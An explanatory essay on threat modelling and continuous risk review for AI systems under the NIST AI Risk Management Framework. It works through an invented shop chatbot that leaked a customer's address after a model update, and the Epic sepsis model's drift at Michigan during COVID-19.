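# Threat Modelling as an Ongoing Practice for AI Systems under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

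## Threat modelling, risk assessment and the NIST framework

Threat modelling is a structured way to list what could go wrong with a system, judge how likely and how bad it would be, and decide what to do about it. Software engineers developed it in the late 1990s to catch security flaws before a product was built. Organisations now also use it on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but the results tend to go out of date, sometimes even when nobody has changed the system. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide that addresses this problem among others. NIST advises organisations to manage an AI system's risks throughout its life, but lets them decide how often to reassess those risks.

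### Origins in software security

Microsoft had a written method for threat modelling by 1999. In *The threats to our products*, an article for the company's internal journal, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) urged every product team to look for threats during the design phase and defined three terms. A threat is anything that might happen, "malicious or otherwise", and have an undesirable effect on the system's resources, such as its files or the data passing over a network. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, such as sending passwords without encryption. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. The phrase "malicious or otherwise" matters for AI because many failures of AI systems involve no malice, and this definition still counts them as threats.

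Kohnfelder and Garg sorted threats into six types, whose initials spell STRIDE:

- Spoofing: passing oneself off as someone else, for instance with a fake log-on page that collects passwords.
- Tampering: changing data without permission, in storage or on its way across a network.
- Repudiation: doing something forbidden and being able to deny it, because no record proves otherwise.
- Information disclosure: letting data reach people who should not see it.
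- Denial of service: making the system unavailable, by crashing it or using up its storage.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining an administrator's powers from an ordinary user's account.

The article was not made public for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, though Microsoft staff published versions of the company's method in books from 2001 onwards.

To apply a list of threat types, a team needs a diagram of the system. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, a 2008 workshop paper, Adam Shostack described the data-flow diagrams used at the company, where he was then in charge of threat modelling for the secure-development process. These diagrams have four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (such as files and databases) and data flows (the arrows between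 them). Microsoft added trust boundaries, dotted lines with different levels of privilege on either side. A typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements. The team then checked each element against the STRIDE types that tend to affect its kind. Earlier teams had brainstormed instead, which may work for experts but gives patchy results that another team could not reproduce.

Some teams start from the assets worth protecting, such as customer records or money. Others start from the attackers and try to estimate their skills and motives. Shostack thought such estimates were hard to make for a company like Microsoft, whose customers face very different attackers. He did not believe any one approach was right.

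In a data-flow diagram of an online shop, the customer's browser is an external entity, the web server is a process, and the order database is a data store. A trust boundary runs between the browser and the server because the shop controls only the server side. The asset is the customer's address and order history. One arrow carries an account page from the server to the browser. Someone on the network might read the page, alter it or block it, and each of these is a threat on the STRIDE list. For the first, the remedy in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) is a confidentiality measure such as access control or encryption. The shop encrypts the connection, and the team moves to the next arrow.

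In the same piece, a practitioner who had spent about nine months building threat models with Microsoft's customers reports finding insecure designs in every engagement. This evidence is self-reported and has no comparison group. It supports the claim that threat modelling finds flaws, but is little evidence of how many it misses.

Shostack later reduced threat modelling to four questions. The team answers "What are we working on?" with a picture of the system, such as a data-flow diagram, and "What can go wrong?" with a list of threats. It then decides how to handle those threats ("What are we going to do about it?") and checks its own work ("Did we do a good job?"). The questions apply to anything from crossing a busy street to a corporate decision, and Shostack is particular about their wording. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024), he explained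 that "going to do" leaves room for accepting a risk or passing it to someone else as well as fixing it. "A good job" covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time.

Shostack's reason for preferring "working on" to "building" is partly an argument against continuous review. A team that asks what it is building will feel obliged to analyse the whole product, including finished parts, and threat modelling can then become a source of "endlessly revisiting decisions". Changing finished software is expensive. Findings about a part that engineers are already changing fit in with their other work, while findings about a part in maintenance look like stray bugs. So Shostack ties the analysis to whatever the team is changing now. That is sensible for much ordinary software, but it depends on the team being the main source of change, which is often untrue of AI systems.

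### Finding, weighing and watching

In the narrow sense, a threat model is a list of ways in which a system can fail, and a risk assessment estimates how likely and how harmful each failure would be. At the online shop, "someone on the network could read the account page" belongs to the threat model, and "this is likely on public wi-fi and would expose one customer at a time" belongs to the risk assessment. In practice people do both in one sitting, and the term threat modelling usually covers both. Microsoft at one point added a scoring scheme called DREAD to its threat models. In a 2008 paper, Shostack objected that DREAD supplied numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgement look like a calculation.

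The weights measure risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad. For harmful events, NIST makes risk a function of the size of the harm and its likelihood, but does not specify the function. Many analysts multiply the two, which can hide differences in severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 both give an expected loss of $1,000, yet a small firm could probably survive losing $10,000 and might not survive losing $1 million.

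An organisation's risk tolerance is how much risk it is ready to bear to reach its aims. NIST does not set a level, and expects tolerances to change as systems, policies and norms change. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has applied its safeguards. The organisation decides whether to release a system, or keep it running, by comparing the residual risk with its tolerance. A second review can therefore end differently from the first even if the risk has not changed, because the organisation may have become less willing to bear it.

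Monitoring is the collection of data on a system in use. The shop might count failed log-ins every hour. A sudden jump in the count is evidence, but a review happens only when someone returns to the list of threats and checks whether the old likelihoods still hold and whether a threat is missing. Monitoring can also miss threats, because staff record what they once thought worth recording, and a threat that was never listed will usually not be monitored. NIST notes more generally that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not mean the risk is either high or low.

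### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and guidelines. Congress directed it to write an AI framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. The provision, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary framework, and required periodic updates after that. Congress wanted standards and methods for building trustworthy AI systems and assessing their trustworthiness.

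NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains why existing standards for ordinary software were not enough for AI systems. The data behind an AI system can change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and alter how the system works in ways that are hard to understand. AI systems and the settings in which they are used are also complex enough that people struggle to notice failures when they happen.

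Version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the two years were up. Federal News Network described it at the time as non-binding and not specific to any industry. An organisation may adopt only some parts, in almost any order, so an outsider learns rather little about what a company has done from its statement that it "follows the AI RMF". In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal documents have used for AI since that autumn.

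NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of version 1.0 of the framework, groups risk management tasks into four functions. Under GOVERN, an organisation sets the policies, responsibilities and culture that the other functions depend on. Under MAP, it establishes what the system is for, who will use it and where, and identifies the risks in that setting. Under MEASURE, it tests, assesses and tracks those risks, before deployment and regularly during use. Under MANAGE, it decides which risks to treat first and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and it prepares for incidents.

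NIST does not mention threat modelling in the Core, but the Core clearly overlaps with Shostack's questions. "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" belong to MAP, and "What are we going to do about it?" belongs to MANAGE. Risk assessment is split between MAP and MEASURE. Estimating the likelihood and size of each impact is one of the numbered outcomes, or subcategories, under MAP, but most of the testing that would support such an estimate comes under MEASURE, as does monitoring systems in use. An organisation could collect data under MEASURE for years without revisiting the list of risks it drew up under MAP.

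### Five things that can change after a review

An assessment before release rests on assumptions about the world the system works in, the model, the tools and data connected to it, the people who attack or misuse it, and what is known about the system. Any of these can change after release. NIST warns in *Framing Risk* that a risk may be latent at one point in a system's life and increase as the system adapts and evolves.

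The conditions in which a model operates can change while the model itself stays the same. Suppose a bank uses five years of purchases to train a model that flags fraudulent card payments, and its customers then move most of their shopping online. Patterns that used to signal fraud now match ordinary purchases. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour, or the relation between its outputs and the truth. Nobody at the bank decided on the change, so there is no release note or request for approval, and the bank will learn of it only by monitoring. Staff need to find out which flagged payments really were fraudulent, as well as count them.

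Changes to a model start with a decision, often made by the developer rather than the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The developer may retrain the model, adjust its behaviour or replace it outright, while the deployer has only bought access. Shostack has contrasted people who analyse a system they are creating with people who must analyse one from outside, and who have different information, skills and choices. A deployer of a bought-in model is in both positions, because it designed the product around the model but can see little of the model itself. NIST observes that developers may not be open about how they measured risk, and that they often do not know how customers will use what they built. After an update, the deployer therefore knows what the change might affect but depends on the developer to learn what changed.

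Every new tool or data source adds an arrow to the data-flow diagram, frequently one that crosses a trust boundary. A chatbot that only answers questions can give bad advice, but one connected to a mailbox with permission to send can also receive text from strangers by email and send its errors to other people. According to Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, tools, memory and additional agents widen the damage from a failure and let failures compound. The model itself may be unchanged, so repeating its earlier tests on the model alone would not reveal the added risk. However, the deployer normally makes these connections itself, so it is well placed to reassess the system before switching them on.

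Attackers learn from one another, so their methods improve even against systems that have not changed. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them, with a new index for attacks on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out actions as well as produce text. An attack's inclusion shows that researchers have described it but not how often anyone uses it, and risk depends on likelihood as well as severity. Misuse can also occur without malice. Users may come to rely on a system for decisions its designers never had in mind, which increases the harm from a wrong answer.

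Finally, knowledge of a risk can change when nothing else does. A researcher may find a failure in a similar product or devise a test that the original reviewers lacked. The danger was already there and only the estimate has changed, but the organisation relied on that estimate when it compared the risk with its tolerance and approved the system. New findings can also concern the whole method of assessment. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof applies to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. An organisation that had treated its pre-release security test as final would have reason to look again, even if its own system had not changed.

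## What the NIST framework says about continuous review

NIST built repeated review into the AI RMF from the start. In Section 5 of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST advises that risk management "should be continuous, timely, and performed throughout the AI system lifecycle dimensions". These dimensions include the setting where a system is used, its data, its model, and its task and output.

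"Continuous" has a looser meaning in the framework than in everyday speech. The framework's online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory. Its *Govern* chapter describes continuous monitoring as tracking unexpected issues and changes in performance "in real-time or at a specific frequency". A company that tests its system once a quarter could therefore call its monitoring continuous.

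NIST says it is "incumbent on Framework users" to keep applying each of the four functions, which is strong language for a voluntary document. Users should keep applying MAP as a system's context, capabilities, risks, benefits and potential impacts evolve, and MEASURE as knowledge and measurement methods evolve. For GOVERN and MANAGE, NIST also mentions changes in what people need or expect from the system. These lists cover most of the ways an assessment can go out of date, including a new setting, a more capable model and a better test. New attack methods presumably fall under "risks", which NIST does not break down.

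By the end of MAP, an organisation should know enough to make what NIST calls an "initial" decision about going ahead, so the decision to release a system is only the first of several.

### Why NIST wants more than one assessment

Most of the framework's reasons for continuous review are in section 1.2.1, which covers the difficulty of measuring risk. NIST cites risks that stay latent until something changes, as well as differences between laboratory and ordinary use. Tests in a controlled environment can be informative, but the risks that emerge in use may differ from the ones the tests measured. For example, customers can ask a chatbot questions that its testers didn't think of.

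Parts bought from other companies widen the gap. The developer and the deployer may measure risk differently, and the deployer may not realise that its use carries risks the developer did not consider. Suppose a developer tests a language model for offensive replies, and a pharmacy then uses the model to answer questions about doses. The pharmacy would learn almost nothing about its main risk from the developer's good results.

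In Appendix B, NIST compares AI systems with ordinary software. Training data can become stale or no longer match the setting in which an organisation uses the system. Changes during training, including accidental ones, can fundamentally alter how a system performs. Large pre-trained models can fail in ways that are hard to predict. AI systems may also need more frequent maintenance, and more triggers for it, because of drift.

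Some of the problems listed in Appendix B also make repeated review hard to do well. Standards for testing AI software are underdeveloped, and teams have trouble testing regularly or even deciding what to test. According to Section 1.2.1, experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and the measures in use may be too simple or open to gaming. Repeating a poor test does not make its results any better, so any sensible review has to cover the tests as well as the system.

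### One fault, followed round the framework

NIST's subcategories form a loop when read together, although NIST presents them in four tables, one for each function. In an invented example, the online shop now has a customer-service chatbot, which uses a language model from an outside developer and can look up orders in the shop's database.

The shop should make some arrangements before anything goes wrong. Under GOVERN 1.6, it keeps an inventory of its AI systems. NIST suggests that staff should be able to use the inventory to quickly find out when they last refreshed a model or how many users it affects. Under GOVERN 1.5, the shop plans its monitoring and periodic reviews, names the people responsible, and decides to hold a review every six months.

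Under MAP 5.1, the shop has estimated the likelihood and size of every impact it could think of. Its list contains wrong advice about refunds and rude replies. Staff monitor the chatbot in production under MEASURE 2.4, which covers functions and behaviour "as identified in the map function", so they count refund disputes and complaints about tone.

Then a customer writes to the shop to say that her former husband got her new address from the chatbot by giving it an old order number and a story about a lost parcel. The conversation had not stood out in the monitoring data because it looked like hundreds of others about late deliveries. The shop learns of the fault only because it has a channel for such reports, which MEASURE 3.3 covers. NIST extends that subcategory to affected communities as well as users, which matters here because the woman took no part in the conversation that harmed her.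 Under MEASURE 3.1, the shop should also have been comparing the chatbot's actual performance with its intended performance to find unanticipated risks. An employee who read a sample of chats each week might have found the fault sooner.

The shop's first response falls under MANAGE. MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk. Under MANAGE 2.4, somebody must already have the means and the responsibility to disengage or switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST's *Manage*, another Playbook chapter, lists reasons for doing so, including a risk above the organisation's tolerance and an impending danger that staff cannot reduce in time. Switching off one component may be enough. The shop cuts the chatbot's access to the order database that afternoon and leaves it answering general questions. Staff preserve the chat logs and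 start looking for the root cause.

They check the dates of the suspicious chats against a record of system changes, which NIST recommends keeping under MANAGE 4.3. The trouble began three weeks earlier, when the developer replaced the model. The old model always asked for a postcode before it discussed an order, and the new one sometimes does not. Under MANAGE 3.2, the shop should monitor pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance, and the Playbook advises doing this independently. The shop cannot tell why the behaviour changed, and NIST acknowledges that poor documentation of such models hinders the search for root causes.

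The shop can still repair the fault. Relying on the model to ask for a postcode was a weak safeguard even when it worked, so engineers move the check into the database, which now releases no address until the customer has logged in. Under MANAGE 4.3, the shop informs the affected customers and the developer and documents what it did. The Playbook also suggests sharing attack patterns and near misses with incident databases and with organisations that run similar systems, since other shops may be using the same model.

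If the shop closed the case at this point, its next review would start from a list with the same gap. MAP 5.2 is meant to prevent that by calling for staff and routines that bring outside feedback, including reports of unanticipated impacts, into the assessment. The shop adds to its list the threat of a stranger obtaining personal data by telling a plausible story. It words the threat broadly because the same trick might work for a phone number. It then returns to MAP 5.1 to estimate the threat's likelihood and harm. NIST accepts public incident reports and outside feedback as evidence for these estimates.

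Under MEASURE 1.2, staff also reconsider whether their metrics are appropriate and their safeguards effective. Refund disputes and complaints about tone did not reveal this fault, so staff write a new test in which employees pose as strangers with partial information about an order. Under MEASURE 1.3, people who did not build the chatbot help with the assessment. They cannot tell how many earlier callers were impostors, because a successful impostor has no reason to complain. MEASURE 3.2 covers risks like this one, which are hard to assess with available techniques, but NIST asks only that organisations consider ways of tracking them.

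Before reconnecting the database, the shop must satisfy MEASURE 2.6 by demonstrating that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that the residual risk is within the shop's tolerance. The new test goes into the monitoring plan under MANAGE 4.1, and further improvements go into later updates of the chatbot under MANAGE 4.2. The managers then return to GOVERN 1.5 and ask whether a review every six months suits a product whose developer can replace the model at any time. They keep the interval but add their own rule that every model update triggers a review, although no subcategory requires this.

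The loop's link between MANAGE and MAP is weak. NIST wants the process to be iterative, with cross-referencing between functions "as necessary", but no subcategory requires a new estimate under MAP after an incident. Organisations may also choose which subcategories to adopt. One that adopted everything under MANAGE but ignored MAP 5.2 would deal promptly with each fault but fail to anticipate the next one of the same kind.

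### Where threat modelling fits

The shop has been doing threat modelling, although the term does not appear in the framework's four function tables, its Appendices B to D, or the Playbook's chapter on MANAGE. The Playbook does recommend two related practices, impact assessment and red-teaming.

In an impact assessment, an organisation considers whom a system might harm and how. NIST advises repeating these assessments regularly and matching them to the possible harm and how quickly the system changes. Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which outside experts or independent staff stress a system to find its failures. Under MANAGE 4.1, NIST suggests holding red-team exercises "at a prescribed cadence" and evaluating whether they work.

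Neither practice fully replaces a diagram and a list of threats. A red team finds only the weaknesses it happens to test for, and an impact assessment may show that disclosing an address would be dangerous without showing how a stranger could get one. A data-flow diagram would have made the shop's engineers consider the connection between the order database and the chatbot before anyone exploited it. But they might have noted that the chatbot asked for a postcode and moved on. They would have had to test the new model to discover that it sometimes failed to ask for one.

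In Appendix B, NIST refers readers to other guidance on security and privacy, including its Cybersecurity Framework and the Secure Software Development Framework, which organisations can use when they carry out MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. NIST warns, though, that guidance that predates the AI RMF does not comprehensively cover attacks on machine learning. Its examples include evasion, in which an attacker designs an input that makes the model produce a wrong output; model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its outputs; and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A security team that applied its usual checklist to a chatbot could miss all of these attacks.

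NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a later companion document known as the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It contains a longer list of risks, in twelve categories, with suggested actions. One category is confabulation, the confident production of false statements. Another is data privacy, which includes leaks of personal information and would cover the shop's fault. The cause of the fault fits a third category, value chain and component integration, which concerns suppliers' parts that an organisation cannot properly inspect.

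A team could use the twelve categories as prompts for thinking about each part of a system, much as Microsoft's engineers used STRIDE. But the categories overlap and mix causes with consequences, so they would need more interpretation than STRIDE does. NIST also limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed in July 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems, and acknowledged that some risks of generative AI are unknown.

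The profile's passage on chemical and biological weapons shows how quickly such a document can become outdated. NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. It limited this conclusion to the best models at the time of the studies and recommended ongoing assessment. Developers have since released far more capable models, so a company cannot rely on the 2024 conclusion without new tests.

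### How often, on what occasion, and against what standard

NIST leaves organisations to decide how often to review a system, which events should trigger an extra review, and how much risk is acceptable.

GOVERN 1.5 requires organisations to decide how often to hold reviews but doesn't set a frequency. NIST lists questions that organisations can answer in their records, including what "an appropriate interval" would be, given a system's purpose, for checking that it is still accurate and unbiased. It separately suggests linking regular impact assessments to a system's impacts and to how often developers update it. A high-impact system that changes every month needs more reviews than a low-impact one that never changes, but NIST does not say how many more. NIST was more specific about its own work, saying in 2023 that it would integrate comments on the Playbook twice a year and expected to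 hold a formal review of the framework by 2028.

Triggers get less attention. NIST tells organisations to set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system after an incident, and to investigate afterwards. Many changes that call for a new risk assessment are much less dramatic. The replacement of the shop's model caused no incident for three weeks, so a deactivation threshold would not have prompted anyone to look. The Playbook mentions updates, drift and change management repeatedly, so a careful reader could compile a list of triggers from it, but it is also possible to follow most of its suggestions without writing one.

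NIST expects organisations setting their risk tolerance to follow the law and any standards in their industry, and to define a "reasonable" level of risk where no such standards exist. It treats risk as unacceptable when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and says development and deployment should then stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. This is the closest NIST comes to setting a limit of its own, and organisations still have a great deal of discretion below it. NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle what level of risk is tolerable.

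### Is the framework too vague?

One objection is that this advice is too open-ended to violate. If one company reviews its chatbot every week and another reviews an identical chatbot every three years, both have determined a review frequency and can say they meet GOVERN 1.5. The second company can also set its risk tolerance high enough for its chatbot to pass.

The NIST framework had to cover a wide range of systems and organisations. In Appendix D, NIST describes it as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and useful for any AI technology in any sector. Some AI systems improve video compression, and others influence decisions about people's lives. A review interval short enough for the second group would waste effort on the first. NIST also argues that organisations have limited resources, that small ones face different difficulties from large ones, and that trying to eliminate all risk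 can be counterproductive. In the Playbook, NIST likewise invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as suit them.

This is a good argument against setting one review interval for everybody, but a much weaker one for saying nothing about what should trigger a review. NIST could have asked each organisation to write down the events that oblige it to reassess a system, and let the organisation choose those events, as it did with frequency in GOVERN 1.5. A small company could have met that request with half a page. Organisations would have lost little flexibility, and a reviewer could later have checked whether they followed their own rules.

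The framework's flexibility also does little for outsiders, because a company can follow NIST's advice to document its work throughout and still keep those records private. NIST acknowledges that using the voluntary AI RMF alone will not give organisations the accountability, suitable incentives and commitment from senior managers they need. The framework is a useful guide to what a review should include for a company that already wants to review its systems, but it puts very little pressure on other companies to do so.

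Profiles could supply some of the missing detail. An organisation can write a Current Profile of how it manages AI risks now and a Target Profile of the outcomes it wants, then plan how to close the gap. The shop's Current Profile would contain its six-monthly review, and its Target Profile might add the test after every model update. NIST or an industry group can also write a profile for a whole sector. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* home page, NIST announced a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. Infrastructure operators have more in common with one another than with an online shop, so shared review intervals and triggers would be easier to justify for them. However, NIST has not prescribed a template for profiles, and a sector's profile could leave as much open as the framework does.

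### Legal weight and evidence of results

The AI RMF has no legal force by itself, though something else, such as a statute or contract that refers to it, could give it some. NIST designed it to be "law- and regulation-agnostic", so organisations should be able to use it under whatever legal rules apply to them, in the United States or abroad. It tells them to follow existing law and notes that legal requirements can influence their risk tolerance.

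The AI RMF's vagueness about review intervals would also become a legal problem if a contract required a supplier to follow the framework. If the supplier had reviewed its system once in three years, a court would have to decide whether that was enough, with little guidance from the text. There would be more guidance if the supplier had never chosen an interval, or had chosen one and ignored it. A buyer who wants regular reviews would do better to specify the interval and the events that trigger a review in the contract.

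In section 4 of the framework, NIST said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It planned to develop the metrics with others and share the results broadly. Meanwhile, it encouraged users to evaluate periodically whether the framework had improved their own management of risk.

Most of the benefits that NIST expects are improvements in how organisations work, such as clearer processes, better records and more explicit decisions about whether to deploy a system. These are easier to observe than a reduction in harm, and an organisation could achieve all of them without becoming any safer. A convincing evaluation would compare harm or failures between organisations that adopted the framework and similar ones that did not. Even deciding which organisations count as adopters would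 be difficult, because each may choose different subcategories.

NIST lists the Playbook, a roadmap, profiles and examples of use on the framework's home page, but no evaluation of the framework's effectiveness. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the agency could have published one elsewhere. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) in August 2026. The draft sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments of AI systems. It may help them carry out MEASURE, but it does not evaluate the AI RMF itself.

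### The revision of 2025 and 2026

NIST called the AI RMF a living document, but the push to revise it came partly from the White House. The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave the agency several tasks, including, according to NIST's summary, revising the framework to eliminate references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

These changes would barely affect the subcategories on review. The clearest target is GOVERN 3, which concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing AI models but does not mention climate change, so it is unclear whether the instruction applies to it. The Generative AI Profile covers misinformation under information integrity. None of the subcategories in the shop's loop mentions any of these subjects.

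The instruction could still indirectly affect reviews. In version 1.0, NIST recommends diverse teams partly because they are more likely to expose hidden assumptions and spot emerging risks. The people who built the shop's chatbot may never have had to hide an address, and someone who had might have thought of the threat at the first meeting. If NIST removed the advice along with the terms, organisations would have less guidance on whom to include in a review. But NIST could keep the advice in different words, since it separately recommends consulting users, outside experts and affected communities.

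NIST announced the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 on 9 December 2026. The new first number marks a major revision under the numbering scheme in version 1.0, though the illustration on the announcement names the same four functions as that version. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so the Playbook's practical suggestions on monitoring, red-teaming and deactivation still correspond to version 1.0.

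## A hospital warning system whose patients changed

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a model that predicts sepsis. The problem arose because the hospital's patients changed within a few weeks when COVID-19 arrived, whereas the online shop's chatbot went wrong because its developer had replaced the model.

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment has to start early, but doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis until later. Epic Systems, whose health-record software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to help doctors detect sepsis earlier, and hundreds of hospitals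 adopted it.

The model is a formula that weighs measurements from a patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold, which was 6 in the Michigan research. The formula is proprietary, so a hospital that deploys the model has a limited view of how it works.

### More alerts from fewer patients

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The researchers lined up the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

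| Weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Some of the rise in the last column would have happened even with a perfect model, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to only about 14%. The number of alerts also rose by 43%, so the remaining patients must have been setting off more of them.

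*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains the Michigan case as dataset shift, a form of drift in which a model performs worse because the data it receives do not match the data used to develop it. In their account, the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have been a useful sign of sepsis could now be caused by COVID-19 instead.

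The letter's explanation is first-hand, because one of its authors chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, but the letter contains no measurements to support it. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy either. They point out that the extra alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections. So there is good evidence that the burden on staff grew, but much less evidence that the alerts had become less accurate.

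### What an alert is worth when patients change

A change in patients can make alerts less reliable even if the model is as good as ever at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Three quantities matter. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who set off an alert, specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have it. Then:

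share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a sepsis prevalence of 10%, the model raises alerts for 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without it. Of the 170 alerts, 80 (47%) are correct.

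Now suppose prevalence falls to 4%. The model catches 32 of the 40 patients with sepsis and raises false alarms for 96 of the other 960. Only 32 of its 128 alerts are correct, so a nurse who used to find sepsis at almost half of the alerts now finds it at 25% of them. Retesting the model's sensitivity and specificity would show no change.

The total number of alerts also fell in this example, from 170 to 128, so a manager who watched only the total might think things had improved. In the 24 hospitals the total rose, so a fall in prevalence cannot be the whole explanation there. If instead a new virus gave many of the invented hospital's patients a fever, and specificity dropped to 80% while prevalence stayed at 4%, there would be 192 false alarms and 32 correct alerts. Only 14% of the 224 alerts would be correct. But a real rise in sepsis would also produce more alerts. To tell these explanations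 apart, a hospital has to find out which patients had sepsis.

### A weak model before the pandemic

Michigan researchers Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did that work for an earlier period in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The model gave no alert for 1,709 of these, or 67%, though it gave alerts in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

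The researchers measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Much of the gap comes from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted, when a warning is easy to get right but of little use. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed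 the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

The last of these patients was admitted months before COVID-19 reached Michigan, so drift caused by the pandemic cannot explain the results. Retraining the model on recent data may help if patients have changed, but if the developer trained it to predict when doctors would act, newer data with the same labels would reproduce the fault. To show drift, a hospital needs the same measurement from before and after the change, and the validation study covers only the period before.

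The model's performance also varied between hospitals, and was worse in those with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model could therefore have performed poorly at a hospital from the first day because the hospital's patients differed from those in the developer's data.

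### Who noticed, and what a yearly review would have found

Nurses noticed the change in 2020 and complained that the model was sending too many alerts. The hospital's AI committee paused it between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient was admitted. The nurses' complaints served as the production monitoring described in MEASURE 2.4, and the committee already had the authority to switch off a system, as MANAGE 2.4 calls for.

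A simple automatic check on the share of patients with an alert might have caught the change slightly sooner. A check on the daily number of alerts would have missed it in the first two weeks, because the hospitals were emptying and the total barely changed. The share began to rise in the second week. If a hospital had set a trigger at one and a half times the usual 9%, the average figures would have crossed it in the third week, perhaps a week before Michigan acted. Banks compare old and new data in a similar way, using a measure called the population stability index.

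A review held every January would have come too late. The January 2020 review would have shown nothing unusual, and the next would have come about nine months after the nurses complained. An average for the whole year would also have mixed the spring with quieter months.

Scheduled reviews can find problems that nurses cannot, though. A false alarm interrupts somebody, but a missed case produces no alert to complain about. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases by going back through almost eleven months of records, much as a thorough annual review would. Their study appeared in 2021, more than a year after the period it covered, and hospitals were using the model throughout.

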